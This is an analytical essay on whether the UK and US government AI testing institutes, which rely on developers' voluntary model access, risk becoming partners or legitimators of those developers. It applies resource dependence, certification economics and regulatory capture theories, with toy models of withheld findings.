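# Whether voluntary access turns government AI testers into partners or legitimators of developers

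## The testing bodies and what mission conversion means

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before the developer releases it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this for their governments, mostly through voluntary access. Developers may lawfully refuse to provide a model, or withdraw it later. The worry is that a tester's job may slowly change because it needs the goodwill of the companies it tests. It may end up vouching for them, or working alongside them on their products, while keeping its official name and standing.

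### The two institutes

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the model to the UK. The government there had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. (The word "Security" replaced "Safety" in February 2025.)

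Governments founded these bodies largely because models were improving faster than officials could follow, and nobody could say with confidence what risks the models posed. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley named deliberate misuse and loss of human control as dangers, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. Governments wanted their own experts who could find out what a new model could do.

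UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and by its own account has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Araujo and colleagues put it at around a dozen staff and $10 million of funding in 2024. It became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A November 2026 Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It still does a fair amount of testing. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft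 and xAI* reports the center's own count of more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Testing is only part of either body's work. UK AISI briefs policymakers, researches how to make AI systems safer and gives out more than £15 million in grants. CAISI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

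Neither institute can block a release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that UK AISI cannot compel a company to disclose anything, order a change to a model or stop a deployment that it considers unsafe, and that companies can end their cooperation at any time. Araujo and colleagues argue that staying out of regulation spared the institutes a good deal of bureaucracy and political trouble in their early days. American testing has also stayed voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next month that the framework was voluntary and that the White House had not released it.

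### What a test involves

UK AISI described its methods in some detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post it wrote while it was still the AI Safety Institute. The post now appears under the name AI Security Institute. The testers start with a kind of harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyber-attack, and map the steps that would lead to it. They then pick tasks that stand in for those steps, since carrying out the real steps would often be dangerous.

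Automated tests are the cheapest method. The model answers questions or works through longer tasks, and a second language model grades the answers against rubrics from subject experts. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a goal. UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. Human uplift studies take the most work. They test whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

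The institute was piloting three tiers of testing:

- Light: automated tests only. These take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard: manual work to draw out the model's abilities, new attack strategies and some expert red teaming. This takes one to two weeks, and testers move to it if the light tier turns up something worrying.
- Elevated: full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, over several weeks, for large jumps in capability or worrying results at the standard tier.

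The developer sets the release date, so it largely controls whether the elevated tier can happen before release. UK AISI names tight timelines as a key challenge and concedes that it has a long way to go before it could claim to bring out a model's full abilities. A test that finds nothing alarming is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is safe, and weaker still if the testers had only a few days.

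### Conversion, drift and layering

Mission conversion occurs when an existing body survives but is redirected to purposes other than those it was set up to serve. The idea comes from political scientists who study how institutions change. In the *Introduction* to their 2005 book *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended to understate change, or to treat every change they saw as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, reprints the grid she and Streeck designed to address this problem. The grid separates the speed of a change from its result, which allows for small adjustments that eventually transform an institution and sudden shocks that leave it much as it was.

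In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen adopt four types of change from Streeck and Thelen. One is displacement, in which new rules replace old ones. Another is conversion, in which the formal rules stay the same but people exploit their ambiguities to turn the institution to new goals. Mahoney and Thelen's example is the YMCA, which new leaders moved over many years from a mainly religious mission to broad community work. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) give a more adversarial example in *Drift and conversion*. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also a restraint of trade.

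Unlike conversion, drift happens without anyone redirecting the rules. The rules stay the same while circumstances change, as when a minimum wage loses value because legislators do not raise it with prices. UK AISI would experience drift if it kept exactly the access it had in 2023 while models advanced beyond what its tests could measure. Layering adds new rules beside old ones. A current example is an American discussion draft of June 2026, described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The draft would have CAISI license private organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, and CAISI could continue testing models itself alongside this new role.

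Mahoney and Thelen also predict where each type is likely. They expect conversion where the rules leave a lot of room for interpretation and defenders of the old purpose have little power to veto a change. Both conditions seem to hold for the AI testers. In June 2026 CAISI still had no statute of its own; Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had just advanced a bill to put it into law. UK AISI is an office within a ministry, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in its mandate within 15 months. Someone could therefore convert either body without much trouble, though the theory does not specify who.

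Conversion in the strict sense requires agents who actively put an institution to new use, but a tester might come to favour developers without anyone having planned it. Mahoney and Thelen allow for this, noting that change can be a by-product of struggles, even when no party wanted it. The term therefore probably still applies, though loosely.

### Legitimators and partners

Conversion here could mean becoming either a partner or a legitimator. A legitimator is a body whose involvement chiefly serves to make a company's conduct appear approved. Suppose a developer gives an institute three days with a new model. The testers run some automated checks, see nothing alarming and publish nothing. The developer's launch announcement mentions government testing, and a hospital considering buying the model takes this as clearance. The institute has acted as a legitimator even though its staff ran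 every check honestly.

A partner works with a company towards shared aims and gives up some of its independence as a judge. Suppose an institute's testers find a way round a model's safeguards and tell the developer, whose engineers fix the flaw within a week. The two teams then plan the next round together and choose the tests the engineers would find most useful. Users may well be safer as a result. But if a legislator later asks whether the safeguards are any good, the institute will be judging work it helped to do.

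The two dangers need different remedies. In the first case, the hospital needs to know what the institute did and did not check, which the institute could publish. Publication would help less in the second case, because the institute has a stake in the answer.

In its own account of its evaluations, UK AISI describes outside evaluators as both verifiers and partners. It says they provide "an independent source of verification" of what companies claim, and that their legitimacy comes from having no conflicts of interest. It says they also improve safety by acting as a "constructive partner" to developers, who can strengthen their safeguards after hearing about specific attacks. UK AISI rejects a third role, certification, because the science is too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Yet it counts support for "public confidence" among the benefits of independent testing.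 If the tests don't certify that a system is safe, it is unclear what the public is supposed to be confident about, and testers could end up legitimizing developers without anyone making a false statement.

Verification and partnership can coexist. An inspector who explains how to fix a fault is still an inspector, as long as the report on the fault still comes out. To show mission conversion at UK AISI, one would therefore have to show that helping companies had displaced judging them, not just that the institute helps them.

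### The baseline problem

Showing that CAISI has changed its purpose requires knowing its original purpose, which is harder to establish than it looks. CAISI is part of NIST, a non-regulatory agency that deals in measurement and voluntary standards and has long worked with industry. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists the needs expressed by US industry among the drivers of its AI work, alongside congressional mandates and executive orders, and adds that the work relies heavily on engagement with industry and others. CAISI's help to companies in 2026 may therefore be normal for a NIST office, in which case partnership was its original mission and no conversion took place.

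The institute did have its own stated aims. Its strategic vision of May 2024, which Araujo and colleagues quote, set out plans to test advanced models before deployment to assess "potential and emerging risks", and to do research towards safety guidelines. These aims are a better basis for judging mission conversion than the general habits of NIST, because mission conversion concerns the purposes for which people set up this particular body. They are still limited evidence, since the US institute had published no overview of its evaluation work when Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024. Much of the original mission was still only a plan, and one cannot tell from that how tough a tester the institute would have been.

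The British baseline is firmer, since UK AISI had published results on four large language models and run several pre-deployment tests by the time it wrote up its early lessons. But the phrase "constructive partner" comes from that same document. If partnership was there nearly from the start, its presence in 2026 cannot be evidence of conversion in the UK.

### The claim and its main rival

The claim that voluntary access converts testers into legitimators or partners is really a chain of four claims, and each one can fail separately.

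1. The body depends on access. It cannot do its main work unless the companies it tests agree. UK AISI lists pre-deployment access, and "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, among its resources, in the same list as its budget. Kalkar and colleagues say of independent evaluation in general that it relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies. The dependence is not total, since UK AISI also tests models after release, when anyone can use them.

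2. The body accommodates developers to keep that access. It might soften a finding, delay it or leave a sensitive test undone. Araujo and colleagues write only that the institutes' closeness to industry has been productive and "might affect their impartiality". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) draws on their work for a stronger statement, that close collaboration reduces the appetite for harder enforcement. Both are warnings about incentives. To establish the link one would need to see what testers did when a finding was unwelcome.

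3. Developers gain approval or help from the relationship. Help is the easy part, because both institutes offer it openly. UK AISI writes of supporting companies' "safety-related decisions", and Digital Watch reports that CAISI's agreements are meant to support "voluntary product improvements". Approval is harder to pin down, since it depends on what customers and legislators take a test to mean.

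4. That service becomes the body's settled purpose. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation on the companies' terms, once it is normal, reinforces a "developer-centered purpose". They offer this as an argument about where the field is heading, without measuring it. A settled purpose ought to show in how a body defines its job and spends its money, and it ought to persist when no particular access is at stake.

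The first and third links already look well supported, at least as far as help is concerned. They are also the least damaging, because a body could depend on companies and help them a great deal while still judging them honestly. The claim therefore depends mainly on the second and fourth links.

The main rival explanation is that political leaders changed the mission. Plenty of evidence from the US suggests this. When NIST announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News'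 *AP sources* (2026) said officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These events can be explained without assuming that the tester feared losing access. They fit a route to conversion that Mahoney and Thelen describe, in which a new political coalition takes power and uses an old institution in new ways instead of dismantling it.

Both explanations predict conversion but differ on its cause. If dependence on access caused it, a law that let CAISI demand any model, with penalties for refusal, should go a long way towards repairing the damage. If politicians caused it, the same law would give the center better access but leave its mission unchanged, because the same people would still be directing it. Timing should also help to separate the two explanations. A change made by political leaders ought to follow elections and ministerial orders, while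 one caused by dependence ought to follow negotiations with companies and appear under governments of different parties.

The explanations can also be true together. Companies may have pressed politicians to change the mission, which would make the politicians the immediate cause and the industry the underlying one. That would fit theories of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public oversight towards its own interests, and it could have happened without voluntary access.

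## Why a tester might accommodate the companies that give it access

The suspicion that a tester will go easy on developers to keep its access rests on resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). The theory explains what organisations do by causes outside them. An organisation needs things it cannot produce itself, such as money, materials or information, and it tends to yield to whoever controls them.

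### How dependence arises

The theory takes its notion of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. As Nienhüser (2008) summarises it in *Resource Dependence Theory*, A depends more on B the more A wants something B controls and the harder it is for A to get it elsewhere. B's power over A grows with that dependence. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* lists the conditions that Pfeffer and Salancik drew from this for organisations. Dependence is high when an organisation needs a resource to keep going, the supplier is free to decide who gets it, and there are few other suppliers.

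Access to unreleased models fits these conditions well. A resource can be critical even if it takes up little of the budget, as long as the organisation could not function without it. UK AISI could lose a tenth of its £66 million and carry on testing with fewer people. If every developer withdrew access, no amount of money would let it test a model before release, though it could still do research and study public models.

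Access is also unusually hard to replace. A carmaker can switch steel suppliers, but a tester that loses access to OpenAI's next model cannot learn what that model does by testing one of Google's. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Jaquette's contrasting case is electricity. Every organisation needs it, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to supply one, so it has little hold over its customers.

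A tester's need for access does no harm by itself while access is steady and ample. The tester is vulnerable because access could stop, so a developer could influence the tester without ever refusing it anything.

The tester's response is less certain. It can comply, pretend to comply, find other suppliers, or try to gain some control over the supplier, for instance by giving it a seat on the tester's own board, which the sociologist Philip Selznick called "co-optation". Nienhüser warns that compliance tends to invite further demands, because other parties conclude from past success that pressure works.

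The theory also suggests how individual concessions could gradually change a tester's purpose. Pfeffer and Salancik expected the units that solve an organisation's most critical problems to gain power inside it. In a testing body that problem is often access, so the staff who keep developers cooperative could come to outrank the staff who write up the results. Powerful outsiders also tend to influence who gets the top jobs. Emerson described a less visible process, which he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in is less painful. A tester might be reluctant the first time it delays a report, but some years later come to believe that good testers never surprise their partners.

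Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed overall, but objects that it does not specify when organisations comply and when they resist. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, criticise the original evidence more strongly. Much of it compared whole industries, and such patterns may not hold for individual firms. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, although American law has banned the practice since 1914. Their industry categories were so broad that they grouped firms that did not compete. The 1978 book's two case studies, of Israeli managers and American defence contractors, concerned governments influencing companies, whereas the worry about AI testers is that companies will influence government bodies. So there is good reason to expect a tester to face pressure, but weaker reason to expect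 it to yield.

The same reasoning applies to the tester's own government. Ministers control its money, staff and mandate, and it can't get these from another government. If CAISI officials report informally to a White House office, as PBS News described, resource dependence explains that about as well as it would explain deference to a developer.

### The decision to publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside assessors in general may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that would put their access to future models at risk, because that access depends on cooperative relations with developers. A simple model can illustrate how strong that pressure could be, though its numbers are arbitrary and it is not a published result.

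Suppose a tester deals with one developer over many rounds, one for each new model. Access is worth v to the tester in each round. The tester cares less about later rounds, so it discounts the value of access by a factor d for each round it has to wait. It now has an adverse finding, meaning a result the developer would rather not see published. If the tester publishes it, the developer permanently ends the tester's access with probability q.

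Losing access would cost the tester d·v in the next round, d²·v in the round after that, and so on. These losses add up to d·v/(1−d), and they occur with probability q. The tester therefore publishes only if the finding is worth more to it than

q·d·v/(1−d)

With v = 10 and d = 0.8, future access is worth 40. The threshold is 20 if publishing carries a 50% risk of losing access, and 2 if the risk is 5%. If findings are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 40, the tester withholds half of them at the 50% risk and 5% of them at the 5% risk.

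| Situation | Threshold | Share of adverse findings the tester withholds |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, q = 0.5, d = 0.8 | 20 | 50% |
| One developer, q = 0.05, d = 0.8 | 2 | 5% |
| One developer, q = 0.5, more patient tester (d = 0.9) | 45 | 100% |
| Five developers, each worth 2 per round, q = 0.5, d = 0.8 | 4 | 10% |

The tester holds back its least important findings, so at a threshold of 20 the public loses half of the findings but only a quarter of their total value. Patience leads the tester to withhold more. A tester that expects to exist for decades has more future access to protect than one that may close next year, and at d = 0.9 it publishes no adverse findings.

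In this model, a tester can accommodate a developer without being timid or corrupt. Its v could consist entirely of public benefit, and an institute that cared only about safety might sensibly hold back a minor result so that it could test a more dangerous model next year. But v could also include the prestige and jobs that come with access. An outsider who sees only that the institute published nothing cannot tell which of these motives led it to hold back.

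The developer also never has to carry out the threat. If testers are careful enough, no developer will have reason to cut anyone off, and the record will look the same as if developers were perfectly tolerant. A history without refusals is therefore poor evidence that q is low.

Among other things, the model leaves out that testers can soften or delay a finding as well as withhold it, and that a developer that ends access may later restore it. If the developer came back after missing one round, the threshold would fall from 20 to 4. The tester also has to guess q, and a cautious official may overestimate it.

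### What makes publication safer

When a tester deals with several developers, each company controls a smaller part of the tester's work, which is why the threshold in the last row of the table is only 4. A company that withdraws while its rivals stay also draws attention to itself, which should lower q. Both advantages disappear if the companies act together.

Testers can also act together. In September 2026, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. If enough evaluators insist on the same conditions, a developer cannot easily replace one evaluator with a more accommodating one.

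A refusal does a developer little harm if nobody hears of it. Publicising refusals should therefore lower q, but outsiders need to know what the developer had agreed to, and in the US they do not. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework. Developers can also retaliate more quietly, by giving the tester less time or a more restricted version of the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights clearly in advance, partly so that a developer cannot narrow them during a review or block a tester from following up on a worrying result.

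Compulsory access would lower q the most, because the tester could publish its findings and still demand access to the next model. A hostile company might, however, comply slowly and grudgingly.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Unlike with voluntary access, these developers must have an auditor. But no particular auditor has a right to the job, so one with an adverse finding may still worry about the next contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists dependence on future work as a reason evaluators might soften their findings.

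### Agreements under the threat of a law

A developer may grant access voluntarily because it fears that a law would demand more. Economists have studied this kind of bargain in environmental policy. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which the threat of legislation induces firms to take part. They returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Both sides can gain from such an agreement, because firms get more flexibility in how they comply and the agreement may cost less to administer.

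A simplified version, applied to AI testing, shows how the threat of legislation determines how much testing a developer will accept. Suppose a law would require a developer to give a tester 40 days with each model. The burden on the developer rises with the square of the number of days, because a short test fits easily into the schedule while a long one delays the release. Forty days would then impose a burden of 1,600 units. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, a developer that refuses to cooperate faces an expected burden of 400 units. It will accept a voluntary deal of up to 20 days, which imposes the same burden.

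A one-in-four chance of a law therefore makes the developer willing to give up to 20 days of access, half of what the law would require. If the tester waited for the law, it could expect 10 days on average (a quarter of 40), so if it values every day equally, it should accept anything above 10. Any deal between 10 and 20 days suits both sides, and where they settle depends on bargaining.

Publication uses up the same goodwill. Suppose the law would require only access, and the developer expects to lose 175 units from this tester's public findings. It will then accept at most 15 days, because 15 days impose a loss of 225 and the total again comes to 400. A tester that kept its findings private could get 20. A tester may therefore have gained more time with models by staying silent, so a rise in the number of days does not by itself show that cooperation is working.

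The 25% probability of legislation is not really fixed either. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models it as something the parties contest. If developers lobbied it down to 4%, they would accept at most 8 days. The tester may also unintentionally weaken the threat if its reports of smooth cooperation persuade legislators that they do not need to act. Governments have other ways to press developers, and the American government has used some of them, but those powers belong to ministers, not the tester.

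Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is more pessimistic. Lyon looks at schemes in which government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals, and argues that these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. Similarly, a tester acting as a partner gives developers help, and one acting as a legitimator gives them good publicity. If Lyon's account applies to AI, the tester might have had those roles from the start because nothing stronger could pass, and not because access changed it.

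When a threat covers a whole industry, individual firms also have a reason to let others do the cooperating. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that a subgroup of firms still has reason to take part. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI looks a little like this. Signing is voluntary, but *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that a developer that signs and complies is presumed to conform to the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, while Meta and the Chinese companies had not. When only some companies cooperate, each one is more valuable to a tester, and offending it is riskier.

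### How a tester can reveal little and stay in demand

The economics of certification gives a reason why a tester might keep the public's trust in the long run even if it withholds half of its adverse findings. Without that trust, it would have no value to developers.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies intermediaries that learn a seller's private information and choose how much to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, an intermediary without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

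For example, suppose that AI models have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that only developers know the scores. A tester examines every model that developers bring to it and announces only which models it has examined. If all developers take part, customers assume that each tested model has the average score of 50. They assume the worst about any untested model and treat it as a 0. Even the developer of a model that scores 90 therefore takes the test, because being treated as a 50 is better than being treated as a 0. Customers learn nothing about any model's safety from the test, but every developer is better off taking it.

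UK AISI receives access from developers where a paid certifier would receive a fee, though it does not sell certificates and declines to certify models as safe. The comparison with paid certifiers works only if customers notice which companies the institute has tested and think worse of the others. They may not, particularly while the terms of testing are secret. Kalkar and colleagues describe an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase they take from a study for the Virginia legislature.

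Even a certifier that wants to inform the public may have good reason to reveal little. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives exact figures for energy use. A voluntary scheme has to attract firms, and a firm with a middling product may accept a pass mark but refuse a published score. A vague label that most firms accept can therefore inform the public better than an exact one that only the best firms want. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) adds that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve their goods, although quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

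Lizzeri also showed that competition between intermediaries can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a second tester could offer to publish exact scores, and the developer that scored 90 would switch to it. But this works only if customers know how much each tester reveals. If they cannot tell a strict tester from a lenient one, developers have good reason to prefer the lenient one.

### When developers need the tester too

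So far the developer has held nearly all the power, but developers also want things from testers, and Emerson's theory allows for dependence in both directions. Davis and Cobb use the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in the same volume elsewhere, and Fisher relied on General Motors as its main customer, so ending the relationship would have been costly for both.

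A developer's main need is probably credibility. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Testers can also offer expertise that developers lack. A government tester may have staff with security clearance who can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, work that a company cannot simply hire a consultant to do.

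The recent history of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, suggests that this need can protect a tester that criticizes a developer. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its reviews of part of a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's access grew after this adverse finding. Five months later Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This is one case, however, and METR is not a government body. The finding was also public, whereas findings that testers chose to withhold would leave no public record.

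How much bad news a developer will tolerate depends partly on what it wants from the tester. A developer that wants credibility has some reason to tolerate bad news, because it needs a tester that people believe would publish it, while a developer that wants expertise needs only a private report. An institute valued mainly because its staff find flaws for free has some bargaining power, since it could stop helping, but it doesn't have to publish anything to be useful to the company.

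Developers can also choose among evaluators. Anthropic's announcement names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentions early talks with several others. A well-known evaluator is harder to replace than a new one, and developers seem to offer it better terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, while new firms had to let it review and approve their reports until they had learned how its models work. A national institute should be in a fairly strong position here, because a developer has no substitute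 for the British government.

But mutual dependence does not restore the tester's independence. Jaquette stresses that two parties' power over each other does not cancel out, since each can still influence the other. If a developer and a tester would both suffer if they stopped working together, the tester has less to fear from publishing, and q falls. But both also have a reason to keep the relationship comfortable and settle disagreements in private. One-sided dependence would tend to make the tester a quiet legitimator, while mutual dependence is more likely to make it a partner that can criticise the company freely in meetings and may see little point in doing so in public.

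## Regulatory capture theory applied to a body that does not regulate

A tester may go easy on developers because it needs their models or, as regulatory capture theory would suggest, because developers have worked to make it lenient. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. But scholars developed the theory for agencies that set prices, issue licences or write binding rules. UK AISI and CAISI do none of these things, so parts of the theory fit them poorly.

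### The main accounts of capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to side with the railroads more as it aged, and to shield them from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter proves only what Olney predicted, not what the commission did. The letter still inspired early capture theorists, including the political scientist Marver Bernstein.

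Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a life cycle of agencies. A public campaign leads to a new agency, which starts with energy and popular support. The public then loses interest, while the companies stay in daily contact. The agency settles into routine and in old age mostly protects the industry. The same could happen to a testing body, since this decline requires only fading public attention and constant contact with companies. Olney's nominal supervision is also close to what a legitimator provides. But the AI testers are only three years old, so ageing can't explain much about them yet.

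The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation from politicians in exchange for political support, such as votes and campaign money. A small group of firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. In Stigler's account, firms typically want rules that keep competitors out. An AI tester can offer them little of this kind because it cannot keep a rival's model off the market. The nearest equivalent might be a voluntary guideline from CAISI that happens to suit one company's existing methods.

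*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988, an early version of their 1991 article) places the agency between a firm and the legislature. The firm knows its true costs and the legislature does not. The agency sometimes finds out, and it can then show the legislature the evidence or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot fake evidence. A low-cost firm earns more if the legislature never learns its costs, so it will pay for the agency's silence.

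Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm $2, because bribes are risky and subtler favours are wasteful. The firm can then offer the agency a benefit worth at most $5 million. The legislature can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency with more than that for disclosure, or by reducing what the firm gains from silence. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a legislature facing this risk will reduce what is at stake for the interest groups.

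Of the classic theories of capture, Laffont and Tirole's fits AI testers best. Their theory is about a firm's costs, but it can be applied to an AI model's dangers. The developer knows most about its model, the tester learns part of it, and legislators rely on what the tester reports. The developer therefore has a reason to influence the tester even if the tester has no power over it. The favours Laffont and Tirole list include future jobs, personal friendships and a company not criticising an agency in public. Access to the next model could be another.

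The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which companies submit more technical material than officials can assess. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 American rule proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. This is only modest reassurance about testers, because they get their most important information privately. They are also more likely to get too little information than too much, since the developer decides what to show them and how long they have.

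In James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, officials come to favour an industry without any deal, because they identify with its people, move in the same social circles or admire their status. They may not notice it happening. AI testers seem exposed to this because they need specialists from the same small field as the developers.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. Almost any policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

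1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

For an AI tester, one could start from the claim that the public is best served when legislators and customers learn of serious dangers in time to act. That claim could be wrong, for instance if private warnings led to many more repairs than published ones. It is also open to political dispute, because an administration that turns a tester towards national competitiveness can say it is serving the public in a different way. Carpenter and Moss note that some people treat what democratic majorities repeatedly choose as the best measure of the public interest, and they consider deregulation that voters have endorsed less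 likely to count as capture.

Showing a shift requires a comparison over time. A tester has no rules to relax, so the change would have to appear in what it tests, how thoroughly it tests or what it publishes. The best evidence would be several years of internal findings compared with the published reports. It would be a shift if a tester published most of its serious findings in one year and hardly any two years later, although the findings were much the same. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for industry influence that weakens oversight in this way.

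Intent is the hardest part of capture to prove. A message in which a developer offered its next model only if the tester dropped a paragraph would be strong evidence, as would records of a company lobbying ministers to stop a tester from publishing. A motive alone is not enough, and even open pressure can be ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought control over private evaluators' reports, for example, but they may have meant only to protect trade secrets. Showing capture would require evidence that a company also meant to suppress unwelcome findings and that the evaluators gave way.

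New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss themselves concede that industry action and intent are hard to prove even in probably the clearest American case, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market. If capture is so hard to prove at a long-established agency, failing to prove it at a young institute that deals with developers mostly in private is weak evidence that none has occurred.

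Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or replace it. If developers persuaded a tester to soften its reports but still fixed the flaws it found, the capture would probably be weak. If the softened reports also led legislators to drop a law that would have prevented a disaster, the capture would be strong.

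### Is a tester safer without regulatory powers?

Araujo and colleagues argue that institutes are better placed to work with companies if they leave regulation to other agencies. They take the risk of capture seriously and suggest that institutes be transparent and keep to research, standards and cooperation.

In Stigler's theory, a developer has one less reason to capture UK AISI than to capture a regulator, because it cannot use UK AISI to shut out a competitor. But a regulator or legislature may act on a tester's findings. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency is worth bribing because of what it knows, and this remains true when the tester is separate from the regulator. A developer that fears regulation may even find the tester easier to influence than the regulator.

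Some protections against capture also apply only to regulators. As Tran and colleagues explain, an American agency must generally publish a draft, invite comments and consider them before issuing a rule. Carpenter and Moss's book covers White House review of rules and the courts as ways to prevent capture. A tester that softens a report has not issued a rule, so nobody gets to comment on the decision beforehand and a court will probably have little to review.

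The division of labour also requires another body to regulate. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the European Union's AI Office was the only body of this kind explicitly tied to a regulatory process. They acknowledged that putting expertise and regulatory power in one agency could produce technically sounder rules.

They also report a worry that voluntary relations between institutes and companies may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. If that is right, the tester's closeness to companies, which is safe only because another agency will regulate them, makes such an agency less likely to exist. Olney expected the railroad commission to ward off legislation in much the same way. Tran and colleagues cite a related argument by Yew and Judge that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

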